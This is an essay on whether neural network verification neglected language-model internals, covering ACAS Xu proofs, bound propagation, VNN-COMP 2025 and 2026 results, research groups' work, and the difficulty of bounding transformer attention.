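# Whether neural network verification was right to turn away from the internals of language models

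## What it means to certify a neural network

Neural network verification is the branch of computer science that tries to prove facts about trained neural networks, much as program verification proves facts about ordinary code. Such a proof covers every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody tested. Since the 2010s, researchers have proved such facts about small networks, including prototypes meant to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding. As the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents grew, much of the field's effort went instead to proving that generated code is correct, certifying networks that steer physical systems, and bounding how often a model fails.

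Whether that was the right choice is in dispute. Defenders hold that no computer could prove a property for every prompt to a model with billions of weights, and that nobody could write down what such a proof should establish. Code is more tractable. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that a language model may propose any proof, because a proof-checking program will reject the wrong ones, so nobody has to trust the model. Critics answer that this leaves the most capable systems, which can do the most damage, without formal assurance, meaning confidence based on proof rather than on testing or expert judgement. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calls formal guarantees for language models a critical priority, but also reports that sound verification of these models is "generally considered infeasible".

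### Networks, specifications and verdicts

For the purposes of proof, a neural network is a function that takes a list of $n$ numbers and returns a list of $m$ numbers. Each layer of the network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values, adds constants, and applies a simple non-linear function to the results. This is most often the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights and constants, called the network's parameters. The function is then fully specified, but nobody can tell just by reading thousands of numbers what it does across a whole region of inputs.

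What should one prove about it? Full correctness is out of the question for most tasks, as Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, explains: people train networks to recognise cats precisely because they have no mathematical definition of recognising a cat. So verification deals in chosen properties. A specification consists of a condition $P$ on inputs and a condition $Q$ on outputs, and Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, state the problem as deciding whether

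$$\forall x:\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x)).$$

The most studied example is robustness, where $P$ picks out all images within a small distance of a given photograph and $Q$ requires the network to give them the photograph's label.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove such a statement or to find an input that breaks it. The field's standard test case comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its advice in a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified avionics hardware. Engineers explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. These networks act as a controller, the part of a system that steers something physical. Each takes five inputs (the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and returns five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and one for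 each of four turns. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and about 13,000 parameters.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of these networks. Property 3 requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and closing. Their verifier proved this for all 42 networks they tried, in just under eight hours of computing. Property 8 allows only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" when the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left". The verifier found a counterexample, an input on which the network gives other advice. It ran out of time on Property 7. The only possible verdicts are proved, violated and unknown, and an engineer learns nothing from "unknown" about whether the network is safe.

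A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property it is given. A program that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes PyRAT, a French tool, as both sound and complete for ReLU networks. The competition's scoring shows that the field worries more about unsoundness than incompleteness. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

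Verifiers sometimes give wrong answers, because an algorithm can be sound while the program that implements it is not. Katz and colleagues admitted that rounding errors kept their tool from guaranteeing soundness. Nine years later, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reported that the fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a counterexample. It therefore helps to distinguish a verdict from a *certificate*, a proof that the specification holds for every input it covers, ideally written out so that a second, simpler program can check it. The competition does not yet require entrants to supply checkable proofs, but its organisers list that as a longer-term goal.

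Even a checked certificate depends on its trusted base, which consists of the checker, the specification and the model of the world. Property 2 of ACAS Xu is an example of a doubtful specification. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow. Thirty-five networks violated it, but the behaviour later turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. All ten ACAS Xu properties constrain the networks' advice, and none refers to collisions. Proving that an aircraft following the advice stays safe also requires a model of how aircraft move.

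### A proof in two cases

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show how such a proof goes. Let

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

and take as the specification that $y \le 1.5$ for every $x$ in $[-1, 1]$. A human reader may notice that $y$ is just the absolute value of $x$ and so never exceeds 1. The verifier has only the weights to go on.

The method that needs the least computation is bound propagation, which works layer by layer to compute a range guaranteed to contain every value the network can produce. Since $x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, the first neuron's output lies in $[0, 1]$. The number $-x$ also lies in $[-1, 1]$, so the second neuron's output lies in $[0, 1]$ too. Adding the two ranges gives $y \le 2$, which is correct but too loose to prove or refute $y \le 1.5$. The bound is loose because the calculation lets both neurons reach their maximum at once, although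 the first needs $x = 1$ and the second needs $x = -1$. In deeper networks, this looseness tends to grow from layer to layer.

Branch and bound repairs the damage by splitting the question into cases until the bounds settle each one. Split at $x = 0$:

- For $x$ in $[0, 1]$, the first neuron gives a value in $[0, 1]$. The second receives a number that is never positive and outputs 0. So $y \le 1$.
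- For $x$ in $[-1, 0]$, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second gives a value in $[0, 1]$. Again $y \le 1$.

The cases cover the whole interval, so two small calculations prove that the specification holds for infinitely many inputs. If the specification had been $y \le 0.9$, these bounds would not have settled whether it held, but testing $x = 1$ would have refuted it.

The split worked because it settled whether each neuron was on (passing its input through) or off (outputting zero). Once every neuron is settled, the network is linear on the region, and linear problems are easy to solve. But each undecided neuron has two possible states, so $k$ of them can require up to $2^k$ cases. For the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network, that is about $10^{90}$. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that avoids exponential time in the worst case. In practice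 the search was much smaller. Splitting on about a tenth of the neurons often settled the rest, and Property 3 took 52,080 splits across its 42 networks. The best tools of 2026 still combine bound propagation with branch and bound, now on graphics processors.

### Behaviour and mechanism

Certifying a model's internals means proving a statement about the model by reasoning from its weights, rather than from sampled outputs or from checks placed around it. This is the work the field is said to have turned away from. The statement can be about different things, and an argument against certifying one kind of statement may not apply to another.

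The proofs so far have been proofs of *behaviour*. They use the weights as premises, but their conclusions are only about inputs and outputs. *BlockCert* (2025) remarks that the usual verifiers treat a network as a monolithic object, and for years the field's specification language did too. The version that Cordeiro and colleagues reviewed could not express a property of a hidden neuron. A proof of *mechanism* establishes which computation the weights carry out. For the small network above, it would show that one neuron handles positive inputs, the other handles negative inputs, and the output adds their results.

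A proof of behaviour differs from a proof of mechanism. The formula $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x$ also yields the absolute value, with one neuron and a direct connection from the input. Any proof of behaviour for either network holds for the other, but the proof of mechanism holds for only one. Somebody who only wants to know that a bound holds can ignore the difference, but it matters to somebody who wants to know *why* a model behaves well, perhaps because they doubt that it will continue to do so outside the inputs covered.

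Work on mechanism is newer. *BlockCert* attaches certificates to pieces extracted from a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes findings about a model's inner workings on a single input and tries to prove that they hold for every input nearby. Understanding a model's mechanism can also help prove claims about its behaviour. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) used knowledge of how a very small transformer picks the largest of several numbers to shorten a proof that its accuracy was at least a certain figure.

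Tests can refute a specification, but they cannot certify that it holds over a continuous range of inputs. If we run the two-neuron network on a million values of $x$, no output will exceed 1, but this doesn't prove the bound for the values we didn't try. The ACAS Xu developers had run 1.5 million simulated encounters, which, as Katz and colleagues objected, could not rule out a fault between the points tested. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, reports properties as proved based on sampled points, and its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound".

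A statistical bound supports a stronger conclusion from the same samples. After 1,000 independent random inputs without a failure, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. This claim is mathematically sound, but it limits only the rate of failure on the distribution sampled, so it does not cover an attacker who searches for inputs that cause failures.

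An interpretability researcher might observe which neurons respond to which inputs, switch some neurons off, see what breaks, and conclude that the network computes absolute values. This explanation may well be right, and it may teach more than a proof of $y \le 1.5$ would, but it remains a hypothesis supported by the inputs the researcher looked at. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how to turn such an explanation into a guarantee by writing a program that takes the weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case bound on the model's performance. If the explanation is vague or mistaken, the bound will be loose.

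### What a language model adds

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a small model by present standards with 124 million parameters, has 50,257 of them. Given a sequence of tokens, the network returns a probability for each token in the vocabulary to come next. Software draws one, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again, until it draws a special token that ends the response. The probability of a whole response $t_1 \dots t_n$ to a prompt $p$ is the product of the steps:

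$$\mu_p(t_1 \dots t_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P_M(t_i \mid p\, t_1 \dots t_{i-1}).$$

A single run of the network is still a function from numbers to numbers with known weights, so the definitions above apply to it, however hard the computation is. The difficulties in principle concern the function's input and output.

A language model's inputs are made of discrete tokens. The images within a given distance of a photograph form a natural set with a simple shape, but no equally convenient set surrounds a sentence, because changing one word can reverse its meaning. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) gives this as the reason verification has been hard to extend to language. One workaround is to use embeddings, the lists of numbers by which models represent text. The safeNLP benchmark in the annual competition draws the smallest box around the embeddings of many rewordings of a sentence and tests whether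 a classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. Almost every point in such a box corresponds to no sentence. The network being tested is also a classifier of about 4,000 parameters that reads the embeddings, not the language model that produced them.

One could instead list the strings. GPT-2's vocabulary allows roughly $10^{47}$ strings of ten tokens, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a sound verifier restricted to querying the model would, in the worst case, have to try them all. That result applies only to verifiers that never look at the weights. Using the weights, we needed only two cases to cover the infinitely many inputs in $[-1, 1]$. The number of prompts therefore does not determine whether verification is feasible, which depends largely on whether someone can describe a useful set of prompts compactly and carry that description through the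 network.

An ACAS Xu network produces its whole answer, five scores, in one run. A language model takes 500 runs to produce a response of 500 tokens, and each run after the first depends on the tokens already sampled. Nobody knows the number of runs in advance, because the model stops when it generates the end token or reaches a length limit.

A language model's answer is also a probability distribution over possible responses. The network's usual last step, a function called softmax, gives every token a probability above zero, so under plain sampling every response has some chance of appearing. The
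 claim "the model never outputs this" is therefore literally false for any output. (Always taking the likeliest token would give a single answer, but that would be a different system from the one that samples.) Wadhwa and colleagues restate the problem as bounding the total probability, for a given prompt, of the responses that have some property a program can check on a finished response. The prompt counts as risky if that total falls below a chosen threshold. Their method adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to individual continuations, so its upper and lower limits are certain rather than statistical, but they apply to only one prompt at a time. A guarantee like the one for ACAS Xu would need such limits for every prompt in a set at once.

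## What the verification community did after language models arrived

Starting in 2019, before chatbots arrived, several groups of verification researchers proved facts about networks that classify sentences, most often using film reviews as test data. None of those networks wrote text, so saying that the researchers retreated from language models overstates their earlier work on them.

### Text classifiers before the chatbots

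The researchers who built safeNLP, the competition's sentence-classification benchmark, cite nine earlier works on verifying language networks in a description that Ladner and colleagues reprint. The works date from 2019 to 2023, and most deal with swapped or deleted words, or with recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text one word at a time. Only two focus on transformers.

The earlier of these is *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), by Zhouxing Shi, Huan Zhang and three colleagues. They used a form of bound propagation that encloses each curved function between two straight lines, and worked out suitable lines for the operations inside a transformer. Their models were sentiment classifiers with at most three layers, far smaller than GPT-3, which OpenAI announced the same year with 175 billion parameters. For each sentence, they computed how far the embeddings of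 one or two words could move before the classification might change.

A year later, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, presented DeepT, a verifier that works with zonotopes. These are sets of the form

$$\{\,c + \alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_m v_m \;:\; -1 \le \alpha_i \le 1\,\},$$

where $c$ is a centre point and the $v_i$ are fixed directions. Zonotopes improve on plain ranges because several neurons can share the same $\alpha_i$. Suppose one neuron holds $x$ and another holds $-x$, with $x$ in $[-1, 1]$. Plain ranges put their sum somewhere in $[-2, 2]$. A zonotope records the two values as $\alpha_1$ and $-\alpha_1$, which cancel to exactly zero. DeepT's version also handles limits on the total movement of an embedding, where an ordinary zonotope limits each coordinate separately. With it, Bonaert and colleagues certified classifiers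 of up to twelve layers, including cases in which an attacker may replace every word of a sentence with a synonym.

Such a proof establishes that a model's label for one given sentence stays the same when the sentence is reworded. Neither group had to deal with the complications of text generation. The field therefore had a promising method for small transformers, but no certified language model to abandon. It is fair to judge the field by what it did with that method.

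### The 2026 competition in numbers

The annual competition gives the best overview of what verifiers can do, because the organisers run every tool on the same questions. In 2026 eleven teams entered thirteen tools. The 30 benchmarks, each a set of related questions, contained 3,618 questions about 553 networks. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the entrants vote for it. Otherwise it goes into an extended track with its own ranking.

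α,β-CROWN, whose team Huan Zhang co-leads at the University of Illinois, won in both 2025 and 2026. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the regular track, or 94 per cent. A verifier written by a coding agent came second. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on five benchmarks, counting a question as settled if the tool proved the property or found a valid counterexample.

| Benchmark | What the networks do | Parameters | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
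|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | classify sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | advise aircraft | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | classify images | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | classify images | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 | classify images | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

VGG-16, an image classifier of an older, convolutional design, is the largest network in the competition. It has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, yet the winning tool settled every question about it and left more than a third of the transformer questions open. Parameter count is evidently a poor guide to difficulty. But the comparison makes VGG-16 look easier to verify than it is, because some of its 18 questions let only a single pixel vary, while the transformer questions let every colour value in the image shift by one step on a scale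 of 255. The people who built the transformer set also excluded images that a simpler method could already certify, so the tool's result of 123 out of 200 understates how many ordinary images it could handle.

Even so, these transformers are very small. One has two layers and the other three, and both label only about 60 per cent of their test images correctly. Zhang's team, which proposed the benchmark, made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify.

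ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proving all 200 properties in the transformer benchmark, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, but this score should be treated with caution. The benchmark's builders had removed nearly all images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to expose an unsound verifier. A program that always answered "proved" would probably get a full score. On other benchmarks, ACT gave ten answers that were wrong or lacked a counterexample, and on a set of mid-sized image classifiers it proved only 35 properties, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN. This doesn't show that any of ACT's 200 proofs is wrong, but α,β-CROWN's 123 is the safer figure for the state of the art.

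The only text benchmark with a published description is safeNLP. Two tools settled all 1,080 of its questions, proving 418 properties and refuting 662, so it can no longer distinguish the best verifiers. Its builders suggest using small certified classifiers to screen inputs before they reach a larger language system. The certificates would cover only the classifiers, leaving the larger system's behavior as uncertain as before.

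The largest open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download, have about a trillion parameters, some 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the larger vision transformer. The competition could not have included such a model even if entrants had wanted it to, because at two bytes per parameter the model would fill 2,000 gigabytes, and the largest graphics card available to entrants has 24 gigabytes of memory. Questions also have time limits, often of a minute or two, because the organisers pay for the computing. The benchmarks are therefore better evidence of what verifiers achieve on modest hardware than of what researchers are trying to do.

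### What changed between 2025 and 2026

Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools in 2025, on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. The field did not shrink over the next year, as the number of tools rose to 13 and regular benchmarks to 24, though extended benchmarks fell to six.

Most of the growth in the regular track seems to have come from seven sets that moved up from the extended track, among them the vision transformers and VGG-16. One overview in the 2026 report still lists the seven as extended, but it has the same 16-to-9 split as the year before, and both the benchmark statistics and the results count them as regular. If the sets did move up, at least half of the 2026 entrants voted to let transformers count towards the main ranking, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to avoid them. However, only six of the thirteen tools settled any of the transformer questions.

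Five sets look new in 2026. One concerns adaptive cruise control, and two cover new kinds of question about the ACAS Xu networks, written in a revised specification language that can refer to several networks at once. A set named "smart turn multimodal" had no published description when the report appeared. Two tools found counterexamples to all 50 of its properties, and no other tool settled any of them.

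Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University built the remaining set from six image classifiers trained with verification in mind. He gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about them, and it ran out of time on 2,994. He then picked 60 from the hard cases and some easier ones, and the winning tool settled 38 of them in the competition. The least accurate classifier labels 41 per cent of its test images correctly. Kaulen presents complete verification of such models as a major computational bottleneck. The field's unfinished work on small images may help explain why it did not move on to chatbots.

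The additions do lean towards controllers. Counting the ACAS Xu variants, seven of the 30 sets in 2026 concern networks that control a system or certify that control. But this interest predates language-model chatbots by years, since ACAS Xu was already the field's standard test case in 2017.

Language models are also missing from the organisers' published plans. Their ideas for future editions include tracking progress from year to year, reducing tuning and testing soundness more rigorously. They hope the new specification language will attract difficult benchmarks. The transformer set still has 2023 in its name, and safeNLP has 2024.

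### Where the research groups went

Publication lists show more than the competition does, because a group can work on problems that no common benchmark covers.

Huan Zhang's group has the best claim to having worked on transformers continuously, though only on small ones. Zhang worked on the transformer verifier of 2020, and the software library underlying α,β-CROWN has supported transformers since that year. In 2024 he and Shi published a branch-and-bound method for general non-linear functions, which led to the vision-transformer benchmark. That year they also published work on controllers with provable Lyapunov stability. Proving this kind of stability means finding a quantity, similar to energy, that keeps falling as the controlled system moves, so that the system must settle at its target. One of the group's competition benchmarks involves proving this property for a simulated quadrotor.

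Guy Katz and Clark Barrett, who wrote Reluplex, worked on other problems. In 2022, they and two colleagues published a method for making verifiers produce checkable proofs. Barrett also published a paper that year on robustness to realistic changes in images, such as shearing. Both papers came out before ChatGPT, so neither can be a reaction to it. Katz has since turned to the internal mechanisms of networks. A 2026 paper of his, cited in Ladner and Althoff's *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), is about finding circuits in vision models with provable guarantees. Circuits are the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour.

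NNV, a verifier from Taylor Johnson's group at Vanderbilt University, has grown a great deal without coming any closer to language models. It represents sets of values as *stars*. A star has the same form as a zonotope, except that any system of linear inequalities $P\alpha \le q$ may replace the condition $-1 \le \alpha_i \le 1$. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the latest version reuses this form for new kinds of data. For video, $c$ is a whole clip and each $v_i$ is one way its frames may vary. For networks that model power grids, the set includes the grid's connections along with the numbers. Supporting a new kind of data then takes a new choice of $c$ and $v_i$ and some code for each type of layer, which probably explains part of the tool's breadth.

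NNV3 can also vary the weights instead of the inputs. Engineers often round weights to save memory and want to know whether the rounded network still gives the same answers. In one test on a network that recognises handwritten digits, Tumlin and colleagues let the weights of one layer move by 0.2 per cent of their range, about the error from rounding to eight bits. NNV3 certified 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. Other additions cover fairness and malware detection, and a probabilistic mode handles networks too large for exact analysis.

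The paper lists supported networks ranging from plain feed-forward networks to graph networks, but no transformers. Earlier versions of NNV listed none either. In 2026, NNV settled none of the vision-transformer questions, though n2v, its new Python successor, settled 20. Johnson's group expanded in several directions other than language models, but it had no earlier work on language models to abandon.

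Gagandeep Singh, who worked with Martin Vechev on an influential bound-propagation method in 2019, has approached language models in two ways. In one line of work, they help build verifiers. Gu, Singh and Singh investigate whether a language model can write provably sound abstract interpreters, which are programs that push whole sets of values through a computation. This does not require verifying the language model's own behaviour. Singh is also a co-author of *BEAVER*, which does study language models themselves, but its method uses the probabilities a model returns and does not reason from its weights.

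The group that has gone furthest into the internals of language models is at the Technical University of Munich, where Tobias Ladner and Matthias Althoff work on the verifier CORA. CORA came sixth in the 2026 competition and was not entered in the transformer benchmark, but Ladner and Althoff applied the same family of methods to parts of GPT-2 to check sparse autoencoders, a popular tool in interpretability research. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes the numbers inside a language model and rebuilds them from a small set of active features, each with a label that people can understand. A safety auditor might read those labels to see what the model is processing, but they are informative only if the rebuilt numbers stay close to the originals.

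Ladner and Althoff turned this into a specification. For a set $\mathcal{H}$ of possible internal states of GPT-2 at some layer, they asked for the smallest $\delta$ such that

$$\max_i \big|h_i - \mathrm{SAE}(h)_i\big| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H}.$$

The difference between the two sides is a small network, so an ordinary verifier can bound it. At an early layer they certified a gap below 1, about as large as the shifts that rewording the input causes in the model itself. In later layers the gap grew so large that they doubt the labels still mean much. Direct attacks also found large gaps there, so loose bounds were not the cause. Retraining one autoencoder with verification in mind cut the certified bound by about 90 per cent. Even then, they could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that the feature would survive a rewording.

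These certificates are about the inside of a real language model, which is exactly what critics of the field have been asking for. However, a full proof would start from the set of reworded sentences and carry it through every earlier layer. Ladner and Althoff write that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model", so they instead ran sample sentences through GPT-2 and drew the set $\mathcal{H}$ around the internal states they observed. The proof covers every state inside that set, but they have not proved that every rewording leads to such a state. They propose to close this gap by verifying each block of the model separately and showing that its outputs always fall within the next block's input set. At the layer they examined most closely, the sets are still about five times too small for that.

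### A retreat, a stall or a division of labour

Nobody announced that neural network verification was turning away from the internals of language models, so any claim that it did has to rest on what people published. No professional body sets the field's agenda. The nearest thing to one is the competition, which chooses its benchmarks by proposal and vote.

A group that had begun to certify language models and then stopped would be evidence of a retreat, but none of the groups above did that. Zhang's group comes closest, since it verified text transformers in 2020 and later put much of its effort into controllers, but it also proposed the transformer benchmark and has the best well-supported result on it. The word "retreat" does partly describe the field's attention, because researchers extended verifiers to videos, power grids and cruise control while language models were becoming the most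 important neural networks in the world. That was a choice of priorities, and one can criticise it without supposing that anyone abandoned earlier work.

The record is better described as a failure to advance. Bonaert and colleagues were certifying twelve-layer text classifiers with their verifier, DeepT, in 2021, while the 2026 competition tests transformers with two or three layers. These results are not directly comparable, because the questions differ and the competition deliberately picks hard ones. Still, Ladner and Althoff, who know DeepT's method for attention layers, report that the resulting sets often become too loose to be useful when carried through a language model. The model in their main experiments, GPT-2, dates from 2019. The field's pace is also hard to judge, because the competition does not yet have scored benchmarks designed to measure progress from year to year.

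The most charitable account is a division of labour, in which the established groups kept to networks they could certify and newcomers took on language models. Some recent papers fit this account. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) extracts the circuit that a transformer uses for one narrow task and turns claims about it into statements that an automatic solver can check over a finite set of inputs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts techniques for training very large models to α,β-CROWN, so that a verification problem no longer has to fit on one graphics card. None of the three researchers belongs to a team in the 2026 competition.

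But plenty of established researchers are doing the same kind of work. Besides the Munich group and Singh, the George Mason University team behind NeuralSAT, which placed fourth in 2026, lists a September 2026 preprint called *ZonoGPT* that aims at verifying large GPT models. Caterina Urban, who helped develop a search method that the French verifier PyRAT uses, co-wrote a paper on a known weakness of zonotopes. *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* (Winninger, Urban and Wei, 2025) explains that zonotopes cannot closely follow the softmax function inside a transformer. A richer kind of set can, but existing ways of computing with it take exponential time, and the three researchers are looking for a faster one. Some of the established field therefore works on language models and some does not, and this division does not appear to have been agreed on by anyone.

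These papers on language models and their components, by both newcomers and veterans, all date from 2025 or 2026, more than two years after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In between, the groups covered here built better verifiers for other networks and a small vision-transformer benchmark, but did not certify any part of a model that writes text.

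## Can a proof about a large transformer be computed?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, thinks a proof about a large transformer can't be computed. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he called model weights "completely intractable to reason about" and said that even a very small model, with a few billion parameters, is far larger than anything formal tools can usefully verify. He gave the talk in 2024 or later, since he discusses *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a paper from that year. He stressed that these were his personal views, and that he likes formal verification but objects to inflated claims for it.

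"Intractable" can mean at least four things here: the problem is hard in the worst case, a verifier's bounds are too loose to prove anything, there are too many prompts to cover, or computers lack the memory or exact arithmetic that a proof requires. Each claim needs different evidence, and anyone who gave up on verifying language models because of one may have been mistaken even if another is true.

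### Hardness in the worst case

In their 2017 NP-completeness proof, Katz and colleagues showed that a verifier for ReLU networks could solve 3-SAT, a classic logic puzzle. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", and the task is to find true-or-false values that make every clause true. Nobody has a method that is fast on every formula, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

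A simple construction shows how a network can contain such a puzzle. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 standing for true. The expression

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - a - b - (1 - c)\big)$$

equals 1 if at least one part of the clause above is true, and 0 if every part is false. To rule out values between 0 and 1, charge each variable $x$ a penalty of $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$, which is zero at both ends and positive in between. The network's output is the sum of the clauses minus the penalties. With $m$ clauses, the output reaches $m$ only when the inputs solve the puzzle. So a proof that the output always stays below $m$ is a proof that the formula has no solution, and any counterexample is a solution.

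The theorem rules out a verifier that is sound, complete and fast on every ReLU network, unless 3-SAT can also be solved quickly. It doesn't establish how hard any particular trained network is to verify. The result depends little on network size, because the construction needs only one neuron per clause and one per variable. It therefore applies to networks like those of ACAS Xu as much as to larger ones, yet the best tool of 2026 settled every ACAS Xu question in the competition. Anyone who cites NP-completeness as a reason not to verify language models has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to aircraft controllers.

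A verifier can also sidestep the theorem by giving up completeness, which means it may return "unknown". Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, estimate that the computation their method needs grows with the square of the number of neurons. That is a lot for a large model, but far less than exponential growth. Transformers also use smooth functions that the ReLU theorem does not cover. Vorobyov and Ilyushin expect these to be at least as hard, but note that their exact difficulty is an open question.

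Worst-case hardness alone therefore cannot justify the field's choice. The practical question is how often a fast, incomplete method returns "unknown", which depends on how tight its bounds are.

### Bounds that loosen with depth

A network with two neurons per layer shows how badly bounds can go wrong. Let each layer compute

$$z \mapsto 2|z| - 1 = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-z) - 1.$$

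This folds the interval $[-1, 1]$ in half and stretches it back to its original length. However many times we repeat it, the output stays within $[-1, 1]$ and its true maximum is 1.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest kind of bound propagation, misses this. If the upper bound on $z$ is $u$ and the lower bound is $-1$, the first neuron is at most $u$ and the second at most 1, so the next upper bound is $2u + 2 - 1 = 2u + 1$. Starting from 1, the bound grows to 3, 7 and 15, and after $L$ layers it is $2^{L+1} - 1$. After ten layers, the upper bound on the output is 2,047. Splitting into cases until nothing is left undecided would give the right answer, but each layer doubles the number of straight pieces in the function. A network with $L$ layers therefore has $2^L$ pieces, so ten layers, with only 20 neurons, have 1,024.

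So a naive verifier has to choose between a useless bound and an exponential search. Yet neither is necessary. On $[-1, 1]$, a straight line above each neuron gives

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + z), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) \le \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - z).$$

When we add the two, $z$ cancels and the sum is at most 1, so the layer's output is at most $2 \cdot 1 - 1 = 1$. This bound is exact at every layer. We can also prove once, with two cases, that a layer maps $[-1, 1]$ into itself, and then reuse that fact. Ten layers then take at most 20 cases. Ladner and Althoff's proposal to verify GPT-2 block by block follows the same logic.

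Linear bounds also loosen on real networks, but much more slowly than interval bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured the difference incidentally, when they split a calculation across two graphics cards and had to use intervals for some of the layers. This moved the bounds by up to 5.64 on a four-layer classifier of handwritten digits, and by up to 792 on a six-layer one. Both sets of bounds were sound, but a bound that is off by hundreds is unlikely to establish which digit scores highest.

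Better relaxations can thus turn a useless bound into a useful one, at least in ReLU networks. Transformers add operations for which good straight-line bounds are much harder to find.

### Attention, softmax and normalisation

Attention is the step in which each token of a text takes in information from the others. For every token the model computes three lists of numbers, called the query $q$, the key $k$ and the value $v$. The token at position $i$ then scores every position $j$, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the values:

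$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_r e^{s_{ir}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j.$$

The middle formula is softmax, and $d$ is the length of the query and key lists. In 2020, *Robustness Verification for Transformers* already described self-attention as the hardest part of a transformer to verify.

Part of the trouble is multiplication. An ordinary layer multiplies uncertain numbers by fixed weights, which keeps everything linear. Attention multiplies uncertain numbers by each other, first queries by keys and then weights by values. Suppose $x$ lies between $l_x$ and $u_x$, and $y$ between $l_y$ and $u_y$. Since $(x - l_x)(y - l_y)$ cannot be negative,

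$$xy \;\ge\; l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y,$$

which is a flat plane lying under the curved surface $xy$. The same reasoning from the opposite corner gives a second plane, $u_y x + u_x y - u_x u_y$. Each plane touches the surface along two edges of the region and falls away from it elsewhere. Averaged over the region, the gap equals the product of the two half-widths. If $x$ and $y$ can each move by 0.1 in either direction, the average error is 0.01. If they can move by 1, it is 1. Ten times the uncertainty produces a hundred times the error.

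These errors add up. A score with $d = 64$ sums 64 such products and divides by 8, so half-widths of 1 give an average error of 8. Softmax then exponentiates the score, which turns an error of 8 into a factor of $e^8$, or nearly 3,000. The error grows with depth because each layer starts from the previous layer's widened ranges.

The 2020 method used one fixed plane for each bound. Its inventors had recorded the second plane in an appendix. Six years later, Huang and colleagues, among them Clark Barrett of the Reluplex team, pointed out that any weighted average of the two planes is also a valid bound, and that a verifier can adjust the mix for each product until the final answer is as tight as possible. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, arrived at the same family of bounds from another direction. The better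 of two lower planes is their maximum, and

$$\max(f, g) = f + \mathrm{ReLU}(g - f),$$

so everything researchers have learned about relaxing ReLU neurons carries over to products.

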